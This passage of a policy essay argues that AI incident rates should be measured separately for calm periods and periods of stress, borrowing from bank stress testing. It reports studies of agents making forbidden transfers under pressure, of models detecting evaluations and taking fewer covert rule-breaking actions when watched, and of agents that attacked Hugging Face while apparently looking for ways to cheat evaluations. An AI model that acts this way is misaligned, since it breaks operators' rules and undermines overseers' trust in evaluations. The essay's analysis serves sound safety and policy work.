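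A lasting rise in the incident rate can make the old through-the-cycle estimate too low even for a calm year. Suppose a chatbot causes 2 incidents per million uses in calm periods and 200 per million during a two-week campaign each year. Its yearly average is 9.6 per million. If the attack method then becomes common and the calm rate rises to 10, a year without a campaign is worse than the old average, and a year with one averages 17.3. The lasting rise in deepfake incidents that Abraham and colleagues found may have been of this kind.

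The baseline level of malicious use seems to be rising. Booth reports that news-based records of malicious AI use, mainly for scams and disinformation, grew eightfold from 2022 to 2025, roughly doubling each year. Closer media attention accounts for an unknown part of the increase.

An attack method can still work after the model is replaced. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection of successful attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. A developer who has just been through a campaign should therefore measure the calm rate again, in the same way as before, instead of assuming it has returned to its old level.

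### Is there ever a calm period?

One could object that popular AI systems are under attack all the time, so any evaluation window already includes attacks and the point-in-time estimate is close to the through-the-cycle one. One could also argue that developers fix flaws within days, so periods of stress are too brief to matter much.

Some evidence supports the claim that attacks are constant. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software and the groups behind it, lists 37 named groups under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026, compared with one under the report of November 2025. The earlier report covered a single operation and the later one appears to be a round-up, so these counts don't show a 37-fold increase. But with that many groups, there may be few weeks when nobody is misusing Claude. Fontana and colleagues' daily figures also show fairly steady misuse over five weeks.

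Risk can still change when people probe a model constantly. In the 2026 competition, people attacked every model continuously, and the success rate for most models was steady. But three models began to fail noticeably more often somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants were reusing an effective method they had found. An evaluator who stopped before that point would have underestimated the rate, even with thousands of attacks in the data. The Grok figures are even harder to reconcile with a constant level, because the number of images rose fourteenfold from one nine-day period to the next.

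The two campaigns were short, as the argument about fast fixes holds, but that doesn't make them unimportant. X introduced its first restriction after eight days and its second after fourteen. If Grok had made images at the late-December pace for the rest of a year, those nine days would still have accounted for about a quarter of the year's images. Anthropic's ten-day investigation began when it detected the operation, so the ten days exclude the time the attackers had already been active.

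A fix also gives attackers a reason to look for another flaw. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted their methods got past defences for which no successful attacks had previously been reported. If attackers find a new method every three months and each fix takes two weeks, a system is under stress for 15 per cent of the year. If its incident rate under stress is 20 times its calm rate, its average rate would be almost four times the rate measured in a calm window.

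## Can a simulated crisis stand in for a real one?

A new AI system has no record of crises or attack campaigns, but its developer can estimate the stressed rate by simulating the stress and counting the failures. Banks have long done something similar, and their experience suggests that a simulation can expose weaknesses that don't appear in data from calm periods, though it can't show how often the bad conditions will occur.

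### What banks' stress tests do

In a stress test, a bank calculates how it would fare under imagined bad conditions. The Basel Committee requires one from every bank that estimates its own PDs. Under paragraphs 36.50 and 36.51 of CRE36, the bank must look for events that could damage its loans and work out how specific conditions would change its capital requirement. The bank chooses the test and its supervisor reviews it. The test must be "meaningful and reasonably conservative", and it must consider at least a mild recession, such as two consecutive quarters of zero growth, but it need not consider the worst case.

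A stress test can show what long-run averages miss. In the earlier example of two banks with the same borrowers, the first bank regrades its borrowers as the economy changes, so a stress test in the calm year would show that a recession would more than double its capital requirement. The second bank keeps all its borrowers in one grade, so its test would show no change, which paragraph 36.53 allows for.

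A bank with no severe downturn in its data can look at how a milder one affected its borrowers' grades, and at how rating agencies' grades moved. This works if the damage grows steadily as conditions worsen. Extrapolating from small outages would have misled Waymo, whose remote staff coped with those but fell behind in a large one.

A scenario specifies how far and how fast conditions worsen, and the bank's models estimate the resulting defaults and losses. Lyon (2026), in *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test*, reports that the Bank of England's 2026 scenario combines a breakdown in trade with soaring inflation and a collapse in output. Supervisors usually aim for scenarios that are "severe but plausible", which doesn't establish how probable they are.

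Past bank stress tests have a mixed record of predicting losses. In July 2010 European supervisors tested 91 banks and failed seven. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but within four months the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks' losses. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the July 2011 test and needed a rescue in October. The test measured capital, but Dexia had run short of funding. In the United States in 2020, by contrast, the large banks came through even though unemployment rose above 14 per cent, well beyond the 10 per cent in that year's Federal Reserve scenario. Enormous government support for borrowers helped them.

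### Four ways to put an AI system under stress

The simplest method is to replay recorded inputs from a past crisis. A hospital could run a sepsis model on patient records from April 2020 and count the false alarms, since doctors now know which of those patients had sepsis. If the model raised 150 false alarms per 1,000 patients in those records and 50 per 1,000 in records from 2019, its false alarm rate would be three times as high in the crisis.

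Replaying a recorded crisis works less well when the system's output affects what happens next. For example, cars that behaved differently during a blackout would have created different traffic from what was recorded. For a chatbot, the tester must also restrict searches to pages that existed at the time, and if the model was trained after the crisis, its training data may include the outcome.

A load test measures how the people behind the system handle heavy demand. Suppose 20 reviewers check a chatbot's riskiest answers before users see them. Together they can check 800 an hour, and they catch 90 per cent of the harmful answers they check. If a tester sends them 1,000 an hour and the software releases the other 200 unchecked, the share of harmful answers that reach users rises from 10 to 28 per cent. The stressed rate is then 2.8 times the calm rate, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.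 A load test of Waymo's remote staff might have exposed their bottleneck before the San Francisco blackout.

In organised red-teaming, people attack a system with its owner's permission. This gives an estimate of the chance that an attack succeeds, but not of how many attacks to expect. The estimate also depends on the attackers' skill and time. The Bank of England's CBEST programme deals with this by basing its tests of financial firms on intelligence about real attackers. The Bank is now updating it to reflect what attackers can do with AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). An AI developer could report a success rate for a stated effort, such as ten experts working for a week.

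Exercises with several organisations test how well they act together. The most useful measurement is usually response time, which affects the severity of incidents more than their rate. For example, an exercise might uncover an out-of-date contact list, and correcting it might cut the time a platform takes to remove a fake video from six hours to one. If the video gets 10,000 views an hour, that would prevent 50,000 views.

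### The European Commission's election exercises

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. In April 2024, before the European elections, the Commission ran a stress test on these risks with platforms, national regulators and civil society groups. According to the European Commission's *Commission stress tests platforms’ election readiness under the Digital Services Act* (2024), the fictional scenarios drew on past attempts at manipulation and included deepfakes, harassment and false information about how to vote. Kroet (2024) reported that platforms took part voluntarily.

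Germany's platform regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, held a similar exercise with the Commission on January 31, 2025, three weeks before the federal election. A Commission spokesperson called it the first for a national election, according to The Star's *EU to test Facebook, X and others on disinformation* (2025). The European Commission's *German Digital Services Coordinator tests platforms’ readiness under the Digital Services Act* (2025) lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X among the participants. The regulator simulated breaches of the law and tested the platforms' reporting procedures. It declared itself "well prepared" the same day (Bundesnetzagentur, 2025). Romania's regulator ran an exercise in March 2025, before the presidential election in May, according to MLex's *Major online platforms participated in stress test before Romanian election* (2025).

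The Commission's accounts of the 2024 and German exercises contain no scores, response times or failure rates, so they can't supply a stressed rate. The European Board for Digital Services' *DSA Elections Toolkit for Digital Services Coordinators* (2025) describes such exercises as optional discussions, lasting between two hours and a day, that help participants understand one another's roles. Such exercises can usefully reveal before an election that nobody knows whom to call, but they don't measure how often an image generator produces a fake ballot or how many fakes a platform misses.

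Regulators could measure response times with fairly little effort. Before Hungary's election in April 2026, platforms told the regulator at a roundtable that it could send test cases through their channels for urgent reports, according to NMHH's *Report by the Digital Services Coordinator in Hungary* (2026). A regulator could send 50 test reports in a quiet month and 50 in the last week of a campaign, then compare the response times. The European Commission is also preparing a protocol for incidents and crises under the Act.

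### Stress tests for AI in finance

In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests to prepare financial firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that the committee wanted regulators to abandon a "wait and see" approach.

In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor, rejected that description but agreed that stress tests would be valuable. Breeden wrote that the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests and analysing a range of economic outcomes from AI investment. An industry taskforce that the Bank supports had also published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI tools.

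Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England's 2027 test of operational resilience will include a scenario involving frontier AI (the most capable models). In December 2026, financial authorities planned to rehearse their response to several AI-related incidents at once. The Bank has not decided whether to test AI's effects across the whole financial system. In October this was one of several options under discussion, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

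Most of these tests simulate a shock caused by AI and measure whether banks can withstand it. They could show how quickly a bank restores payments after an AI-assisted attack, but not how often the bank's own AI agents fail under stress.

The Bank's work on trading agents comes closer. Breeden's letter describes simulations, developed with other countries' authorities, of when AI agents would trade alike. If the agents all react the same way to a signal, their sales cluster like the failures in the earlier example of 1,000 AI systems, and a market that is calm on most days occasionally crashes. A simulation could estimate how closely the agents' decisions move together, something firms can't learn by testing each agent alone.

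### An experiment with tools and pressure

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) measured how constructed pressure changes a model's behaviour. They built a simulated bank and asked two language models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, to transfer money. The rules forbade transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger sum to get round the limit.

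Each model faced 250 requests in each of three settings, for 1,500 runs in total. In the first setting, the model could only reply in text. In the second, it had a transfer tool, and the simulated bank recorded forbidden transfers but let them through. In the third, it had the tool, but the bank blocked forbidden transfers. None of the requests was an attack. Fifty were plain, and the rest added one of four kinds of pressure. The table gives the share of runs with tools in which the model made or attempted a forbidden transfer.

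| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguity: the transfer is called an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Complexity: the model must do arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Authority: someone claims to override the rules | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency: the stakes are high | 12% | 18% |

Yu and colleagues contrast these rates with "perfect compliance" in the text-only setting, but the contrast is partly built in, because a model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer. It can still give bad advice, as Mistral did in 18 per cent of the complex requests, 18 per cent of the emergencies and 2 per cent of the authority cases. The comparison is most striking for Llama, which never gave bad advice in text but broke the rules in 63 per cent of plain requests once it had the tool. An evaluator who tested only the chat version would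 have missed this, however much pressure the test applied.

Pressure affected the models differently. An emergency cut Llama's rate to about a fifth of its rate for plain requests but raised Mistral's from zero to 18 per cent. A developer who assumed that an emergency is always the hardest test would have been wrong about Llama. Mistral's zero comes from only 50 different plain requests, so its true rate could be as high as about 6 per cent. Even at that rate, ambiguity would have multiplied it by about 13.

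Yu and colleagues also report that Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82 per cent of complex cases but completed them in only 41 per cent, which they take as evidence that guardrails hide risk. However, 41 is half of 82, and the bank blocked transfers in exactly half of the runs with tools. The gap may therefore only reflect how many runs they counted.

They warn that their rates are higher than those in routine use, because they designed the requests to expose failures and users rarely meet such combinations of pressure. Both models are also much less capable than those of late 2026. The experiment is good evidence that tools and wording can greatly change a failure rate, but its percentages shouldn't be used to forecast how often current agents will fail.

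### From a simulated rate to an expected one

A simulation gives the failure rate in the situations the tester chose. To get an expected rate, the developer needs to know how often those situations arise.

The choice of situations can change which model looks safer and by how much. Averaged over the five types of request, Llama broke the rules in 57 per cent of runs with tools and Mistral in 35 per cent. If 95 per cent of real requests for forbidden transfers were plain and the rest were spread evenly over the other four types, Llama's rate would be 63 per cent and Mistral's 2.2 per cent.

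Suppose a bank uses an agent that, like Mistral, makes or attempts a forbidden transfer in 76 per cent of ambiguous cases, and that it makes no other mistakes. On ordinary days, 1 request in 1,000 is of this kind. In a crisis, when staff are hurriedly correcting errors, it is 1 in 100. The incident rate is then 7.6 per 10,000 requests in calm periods and 76 per 10,000 in a crisis. Weighting the two rates by their shares of use gives the average:

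| Share of requests made in a crisis | Average rate if 1 crisis request in 100 is ambiguous | Average rate if 1 in 20 is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3 per 10,000 | 11 per 10,000 |
| 5% | 11 per 10,000 | 26 per 10,000 |
| 20% | 21 per 10,000 | 82 per 10,000 |

The same test result is consistent with averages that differ by a factor of ten. The sampling error in the 76 per cent is only about 8 points either way. Running the test on thousands more requests would reduce that error but leave almost all of the uncertainty in the average.

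The frequency of some kinds of stress is fairly easy to find. Electricity companies record outages, and election dates are public. These records don't depend on AI, so even for a new system, they may go back decades before its launch. For attacks, the developer may have only a range of possible frequencies, and should then report the average as a range too.

The frequency assigned to a simulated crisis must match its severity. If a robotaxi company simulates the worst blackout in twenty years and applies the result to every outage, it will overestimate its average rate of harm. If it counts only the worst blackout, it will leave out the harm from smaller ones. It could instead simulate a small, a medium and a large outage and weight each result by how often outages of that size occur.

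### Surprises that the scenario leaves out

People write scenarios from what they remember or expect. The European toolkit sensibly recommends using past incidents or anticipated threats, but this excludes threats that nobody anticipated. Waymo improved how its cars handle dark traffic signals after the 2025 blackout, but the cars then got stuck in holiday traffic in July 2026 and on flooded streets in November.

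The Bank of England has had the same difficulty with AI. Its current test of private markets includes a fall in the value of AI companies and a slowdown in AI development. Claims Journal reports that since the test began, officials have also become concerned about AI agents that trade alike and models that expose weaknesses in cyber defences. By November, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described advances in AI as making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability.

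A test doesn't always have to name the cause of a crisis. A load test can triple the number of requests for human help without specifying whether a blackout, a flood or a parade caused them. Banks use reverse stress tests, which start from a failure and work backwards to the conditions that would produce it. A robotaxi company could similarly find the number of requests at which waiting times become dangerous, then look for events that could cause that many. This covers more surprises than a test of a single scenario does, but only for failures the company has thought to measure.

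### When a model recognises the test

A simulated crisis also gives the wrong rate if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an 83 per cent chance of rating a random test as more test-like than a random real case. For people, the figure was 92 per cent. Newer models may well do better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

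Recognising a test can also change a model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when the models were aware of being evaluated.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a simulated crisis could hide some of the effect of stress, because it may look more artificial than an ordinary request. Suppose a model fails in 1 per cent of real calm cases and 10 per cent of real stressed ones, but never fails when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20 per cent of calm tests and 60 per cent of stressed ones, the tester will measure failure rates of 0.8 per cent in calm tests and 4 per cent in stressed ones. Stress would then appear to raise the failure rate fivefold, when it really raises it tenfold.

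A simulated crisis can also overstate the risk. Many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had probably been looking for ways to cheat in an evaluation. Knowing that they were being tested may have encouraged their behaviour. If so, the same agents might behave better at ordinary work.

A model is less likely to recognise a test that replays real inputs. A developer can also run a new model on a copy of live traffic without sending its answers to users. Both methods are harder to use for an agent that acts on the world, because someone has to simulate the results of its actions. In calm periods, a developer can compare the failure rate on ordinary tests with the rate on live traffic to see how inaccurate the tests are, but the gap may be different under stress.

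Human staff recognise tests too. Reviewers who know a drill starts at ten will be at their desks, so an unannounced load test gives a better estimate of their capacity. Even then, the developer should compare the simulation's prediction with the first real episode. If the simulation predicted 40 incidents per million uses and the real rate was 120, the developer should raise the estimate for similar events and find out what the simulation left out.

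## How could rules require evaluations to cover periods of stress?

None of the main AI rules in Europe and the United States requires a developer to measure how often its system causes harm under stress. Under most, developers report single incidents or describe risks in general terms. But parts of a better rule already exist in the EU's code for general-purpose AI, its election guidance and bank regulation.

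### What present rules say about the period measured

The table shows whether each rule fixes how long to measure, what to divide incidents by, or which bad conditions to include.

| Rule | Period | Denominator | Stress condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: monitoring of high-risk systems | The system's whole lifetime | None | None |
| EU AI Act: serious incidents | None; one report per event | None | None |
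| EU code for general-purpose AI | None; new report at least every six months | None | In part: attacks, and conditions that would undo the safety argument |
| EU Digital Services Act: risk assessment | Yearly | None | Risks to elections and public security |
| EU election guidelines (not binding) | From one to six months before the campaign to a month after the vote | None | Elections |
| EU Digital Services Act: crisis mechanism | Up to three months, with one extension | None | A serious threat to public security or health |
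| California's SB 53 | None; one report per event | None | None |
| California's robotaxi reporting | Quarterly | Miles driven | None |
| US pre-release framework | Up to 30 days before release | None published | None published |

The AI Act has the broadest monitoring duty. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. That time will probably include some periods of stress, but the provider doesn't have to separate them from calm periods or count how often people used the system. Article 9 requires the provider to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which covers some attacks but not how often they happen.

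The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July, postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same dates for the duty to report serious incidents. The amendments also require the Commission to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline. The Commission could easily use the template to ask for separate rates for calm and stressed periods. The template will have less force than the original Act intended, because the Act promised a binding measure and the amendments require only guidance.

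Once the duty to report serious incidents applies, national authorities will have seven days to act on a report, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. For some high-risk systems, including many built by the developer of the underlying model, reports will go to the European Commission's AI Office instead. The Commission's draft guidance on these reports, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), is meant to align them with the OECD's framework where possible. Common definitions would make it easier to pool incidents from several companies, but the reports would still lack a denominator.

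Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Those duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which contains the code's safety rules, requires "appropriate" monitoring after release and lets developers express a risk as a word such as "moderate". Although it sets no minimum monitoring period, developers must update their report on a leading model at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or one of two other exceptions applies.

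Two provisions of the code could still support a stress requirement. A developer must add a safety margin, much like a bank's margin of conservatism, to allow for errors in its assessment and for people bypassing its safeguards. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for the model's safety would no longer hold, and update its report if one occurs. The developer could choose whether to list an attack campaign among these conditions.

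The code has gaps even for single incidents. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed the attack to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

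The Digital Services Act has provisions for periods of stress. Its yearly risk assessments must cover elections and public security. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines advise platforms to have extra safeguards in place well before a vote and for at least a month after it. In a crisis, the Commission can order platforms to check whether their services are making the threat worse, and to act if so. These measures call for more care at such times, but they don't require anyone to count failures per use in those months or compare them with a quiet period.

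California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" one at a time. The state's robotaxi rules are better suited to measuring a rate, because companies report both events and miles. But companies don't have to report emergencies separately, so data from a blackout are merged into a quarterly total. The California Public Utilities Commission is now revising these rules. At its January 2026 hearing, Commissioner Matthew Baker put the safety of fare-paying passengers first and said the Commission wanted only data that would help protect them. If the Commission takes that literally, the figures would omit the ambulance and fire crew that robotaxis blocked during the San Francisco blackout.

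In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The Lawfare analysis "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The government's tests may include simulated attacks, but the administration has refused to release information about them. An unreleased model has no public users, so testing it before release can't measure how often incidents occur in public use, in either calm periods or periods of stress.

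### Why rules built on single events miss accumulated harm

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reporting criteria would pick up the incidents they are meant to catch. The researchers drew up eight criteria from AI law and from older reporting systems in fields such as public health and finance, then applied them to ten documented incidents. Five qualified for an international response, two qualified for an alert, and three required no action.

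The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, but were harder to apply to the wave of sexualised images made by Grok. At the peak, Grok made about 6,700 of these images an hour, but a single image might score only 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, and the researchers required a 4. Even millions of images would not have qualified if judged one at a time. The wave qualified only because, under one of the eight criteria, incidents with a common cause are judged together.

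Even then, the result depended on judgement. Gomez and colleagues report that, under the scale's numerical definitions, neither the Grok wave nor a case of psychological harm from chatbots reached level 4 in any category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to add those scores up. Under a strict reading of their own rule, neither case should have qualified.

Legal thresholds can also exclude harm that is spread over many small incidents. As Gomez and colleagues point out, SB 53 sets its threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. A medical chatbot whose bad advice seriously injured one person a day would injure 365 people in a year without reaching that threshold. The AI Act refers to harm spreading "at scale", but the researchers found no mechanism in it for grouping incidents.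 Under the EU's rules for banks' computer failures, banks must combine related incidents with the same root cause before comparing them with the reporting thresholds.

Some harms have no distinct events to group. Citing OpenAI, Gomez and colleagues say that about 500,000 ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts each week. Treating this as an incident would trigger a rule permanently, but the harm is too serious to ignore. Gomez and colleagues propose a solution from finance, where firms record their usual fraud losses and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm would raise the alarm.

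A baseline that moves forward over time can hide a gradual rise in risk. Suppose a chatbot's incident rate rises by 10 per cent a month. The rate more than triples in a year, but it is never more than about a third above its level three months earlier. If the company compares each month with the previous quarter and sets its alarm at a 50 per cent increase, the alarm will never go off. With a baseline fixed in January, it would go off in June.

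The study is good evidence of a flaw in how these rules work, but it can't show how often the laws would miss an incident. The researchers chose the ten cases and tested their own criteria, and other assessors might have classified some cases differently. The study also concerns which events to report, and even perfect reporting of those events would not give a regulator the number of uses or data from a calm period for comparison.

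### Six ways to cover stress

A rule could deal with missing stress in several ways. The table compares them using cases from earlier sections.

| Requirement | What it would have caught | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum number of months | Trouble that recurs each year, such as holiday traffic | The Grok wave, which began within weeks of a new feature |
| A required mix of calm and stressed periods | An estimate from one quiet quarter | A large blackout, if small outages counted as the stress |
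| A minimum amount of use under stress | A claim of safety that rests on a handful of stressed cases | Differences between one episode and the next |
| Separate rates for each kind of period | A bad day hidden in a yearly average | Any kind of stress that has not yet occurred |
| A fixed multiplier on the calm rate | Part of the shortfall in almost any system | Most of the shortfall where stress raises the rate a hundredfold |
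| Simulation plus a margin | The queue for Waymo's remote staff, and what Grok's image editor would produce | Failures that nobody thought to simulate |

The main attraction of requiring a minimum number of months is that it is easy to check. But the chatbot in the running example, which has 2 incidents per million uses in calm periods and 40 under stress, has a 13.5 per cent chance of going a full year without a stress episode starting. A developer can therefore meet a one-year minimum and still report only 2 incidents per million uses.

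A rule could require a minimum number of stressed uses so that evaluations don't rely on small samples. Showing that a chatbot's stressed rate is below 40 incidents per million uses takes about 75,000 stressed uses without an incident. A service with 1,000 uses a day and 18 stressed days a year would need more than four years to reach that number. A service with a million uses a day would reach it within two hours of an attack starting, but all 75,000 uses would come from that one attack. The rule therefore also has to set a minimum number of stressed episodes.

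A multiplier requires no data from periods of stress. If a regulator doubled every calm rate, the chatbot's estimate would be 4 per million, close to its true average of 3.9. The same estimate would be almost twice the true average of 2.1 if stress only doubled the chatbot's rate, and about a third of the true average of 11.9 if stress raised the rate a hundredfold. Like the output floor for banks, a multiplier is crude but hard to manipulate. It also gives a developer no reason to make its system safer under stress, because the estimate depends only on the calm rate.

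No single requirement is enough, but they complement each other. Separate rates show the effect of stress where data exist, simulation and pooled data fill the gaps, and a margin covers some of the remaining uncertainty. The multiplier is best kept for developers that offer no evidence.

### A model rule

The rule below combines these elements. No regulator has proposed it. The last column shows which parts come from bank rules and which are inferred from the AI evidence.

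| Clause | Text | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before measurement begins, the regulator lists the stress regimes for each type of system and defines what starts and ends each one. | Inferred. Banks mostly judge for themselves what counts as a bad year. |
| 2 | Someone other than the developer declares that a regime has begun or ended. | Inferred. |
| 3 | The developer reports incidents and exposure for calm periods and for each regime, with the number of episodes. | Partly from banks, which record defaults and borrowers for each year. Splitting by regime is inferred. |
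| 4 | If a regime is missing from the data, the developer must adjust its average upwards and then add a margin. | Bank rules. |
| 5 | The developer may fill gaps with pooled data or simulations, with a larger margin. | Bank rules for pooling and the margin. Using simulated rates is inferred. |
| 6 | After a material change to the system, the developer estimates both rates again. | Partly from banks, which review estimates yearly and when lending practices change. |
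| 7 | Until real episodes of each regime have been observed, the regulator limits use under stress. | Inferred, though the EU code suggests expanding access in stages. |
| 8 | The developer also monitors the current rate, but may not relax safeguards because that rate is low. | Banks keep both kinds of estimate. The restriction is inferred. |

Rules could define periods of stress in advance, so that a developer can't decide after a bad week that the week shouldn't count. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar point about the EU code, under which developers set their risk tiers beforehand and so can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. The definitions should use measurable triggers, like the EU's thresholds for reporting banks' computer failures, which include 10 per cent of users affected or more than 24 hours of disruption. For a robotaxi, the trigger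 might be a power cut that knocks out a tenth of a city's traffic signals.

The trigger also must not be based on the incident rate. Suppose a chatbot with a million uses a day has no stress all year and causes two incidents on an average day. By chance, it will have five or more on about 19 days. If the regulator labelled those days as stress, the stressed rate would seem to be more than twice the average, even though nothing had changed.

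Election authorities already publish the dates needed for clause 2, and city officials declare emergencies. Waymo's lawyer told the California Public Utilities Commission that the city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home during the San Francisco blackout. Attacks are harder to date because the developer usually sees them first, and sometimes nobody sees them for weeks. The developer should have to notify the regulator when it finds one, and then move the days already affected from the calm total to the stressed one.

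According to Gomez and colleagues, developers hold most of the early evidence of an incident and have the least incentive to report it, which is a reason to make such reports mandatory. Other parties can fill some gaps. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91 per cent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft in the United States are recorded in the aviation regulator's systems. Most reports come through one channel, but air traffic staff supply 7 per cent of them and add details to another 7 per cent.

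Wei and Heim also warn that a reporting system rarely works well for both learning and punishment, because people report less when they fear a fine. For the pooled data in clause 5, a regulator could therefore collect the logs in confidence and publish only the combined result, such as how much the last five attack campaigns raised incident rates. It would still need a separate way to investigate companies that break the rules.

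*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) provides a good definition of a material change for clause 6. Developers would write down their argument that a system is safe, then report within 24 hours any event that weakens one of the argument's claims. If the chatbot's developer has claimed that campaigns take up at most 5 per cent of the year, a third nine-day campaign in the same year would weaken that claim and require a new estimate, even though the software hasn't changed.

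### The rule applied to the chatbot

Suppose the chatbot's developer has 90 calm days of data, with 90 million uses and 180 incidents. Today it could report a rate of 2 incidents per million uses, but under clause 4 it couldn't use that rate as its average, because the data contain no attack campaign.

In the regulator's pooled records for similar chatbots, campaigns take up 5 per cent of days. On average they multiply the incident rate by 20, and the worst multiplied it by 40. If use is equal on all days, the adjusted average is 3.9 per million. To add a margin, the developer has to assume that campaigns are as bad as the worst on record, which gives a stressed rate of 80 per million and raises the average to 5.9.

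Suppose that under clause 7 the regulator accepts at most 20 incidents on a stressed day. At 80 incidents per million uses, the developer may allow 250,000 uses on such a day. It can keep allowing a million on calm days if it can reduce use quickly once a campaign begins. Otherwise, the 250,000 limit applies every day.

Then a campaign begins, and the chatbot causes 90 incidents in 2.25 million uses over nine days. The measured stressed rate is 40 per million, with a range of about 32 to 49 from chance alone. That range covers only this campaign, and the next could be worse. If the regulator lowers its cautious figure from 80 to 50 per million, the limit rises to 400,000 uses. A developer that improved its safeguards enough to halve that figure could then double its limit, which would be impossible under a fixed multiplier.

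### Delay and short-lived models

Waiting for a bad period could keep a useful system off the market for years. Waymo estimates that its cars have about 3.2 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If a regulator had halved Waymo's four million miles a week until the next blackout, and people had driven those miles instead, there would have been about six more injury crashes every week. Those crashes could easily do more harm than one day of blocked streets.

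This objection is strong against a long mandatory wait but much weaker against a limit that applies only under stress. Waymo could have kept its full fleet running on ordinary days and withdrawn most of it when the blackout cut power to the traffic signals. But a stress-only limit works only if the stress is noticed in time. The blackout was obvious within minutes, whereas a hidden attack might run for days while the system stays in full use. For hidden attacks, the regulator must either impose a permanent limit or accept some uncontrolled risk.

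Developers also replace models before a long window ends. If campaigns begin at random twice a year and a developer replaces its model every four months, about half of all versions will be replaced before a new campaign begins. The developer should therefore keep one record for the service across all versions. Over two years, that record would cover six versions and about four campaigns. The developer can use the multiple from those campaigns as a starting point for its next version, but it needs a wider margin and a new simulation because successive models may respond differently.

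### Gaining data without causing harm

A rule can require stressed data without rewarding a developer for exposing many people to danger, because a fairly small number of uses gives a rough idea of the stressed rate. At the chatbot's true stressed rate, 75,000 uses would cause about three incidents, while nine days of full service at a million uses a day would cause 360. The other 357 incidents would make the estimate more precise, but that is a lot of harm for the added precision.

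The rule should never require a developer to continue a service that it wants to suspend, or to switch off a safeguard that protects real users. Developers can gather evidence from periods of stress that happen anyway, from copies of live traffic where the answers are not sent to anyone, and from tests on volunteers. A developer that always suspends its service during an emergency would have no stressed rate to report, so it should be able to meet the requirement by showing that it can stop in time. For robotaxis, this means getting the cars off the streets as well as refusing new passengers.

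### Gaming the definitions

A company could try to lower its reported risk by declaring too many days stressful. Suppose the chatbot's developer persuades the regulator to count 36 days a year as stress instead of the true 18. The extra days are calm, so the stressed rate falls from 40 to 21 per million, which hides how bad an attack is. The average for the year stays at 3.9 because it still counts every incident. A regulator could guard against this by also asking for the rate in the worst week.

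Changing what counts as an incident would be a more effective way for a company to evade the rule. A robotaxi company that reports only crashes can include every blackout in its figures and still look safe. A company can also choose a convenient denominator. In the Grok case, misuse looked steady per image but rose sharply per reply. The regulator should define both the incidents and the denominator before it sees the results, and should count harm to bystanders as well as users. It will sometimes choose badly, so it should be able to change a definition, provided that developers recalculate earlier figures using the new one.

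### Loosening safeguards after a quiet period

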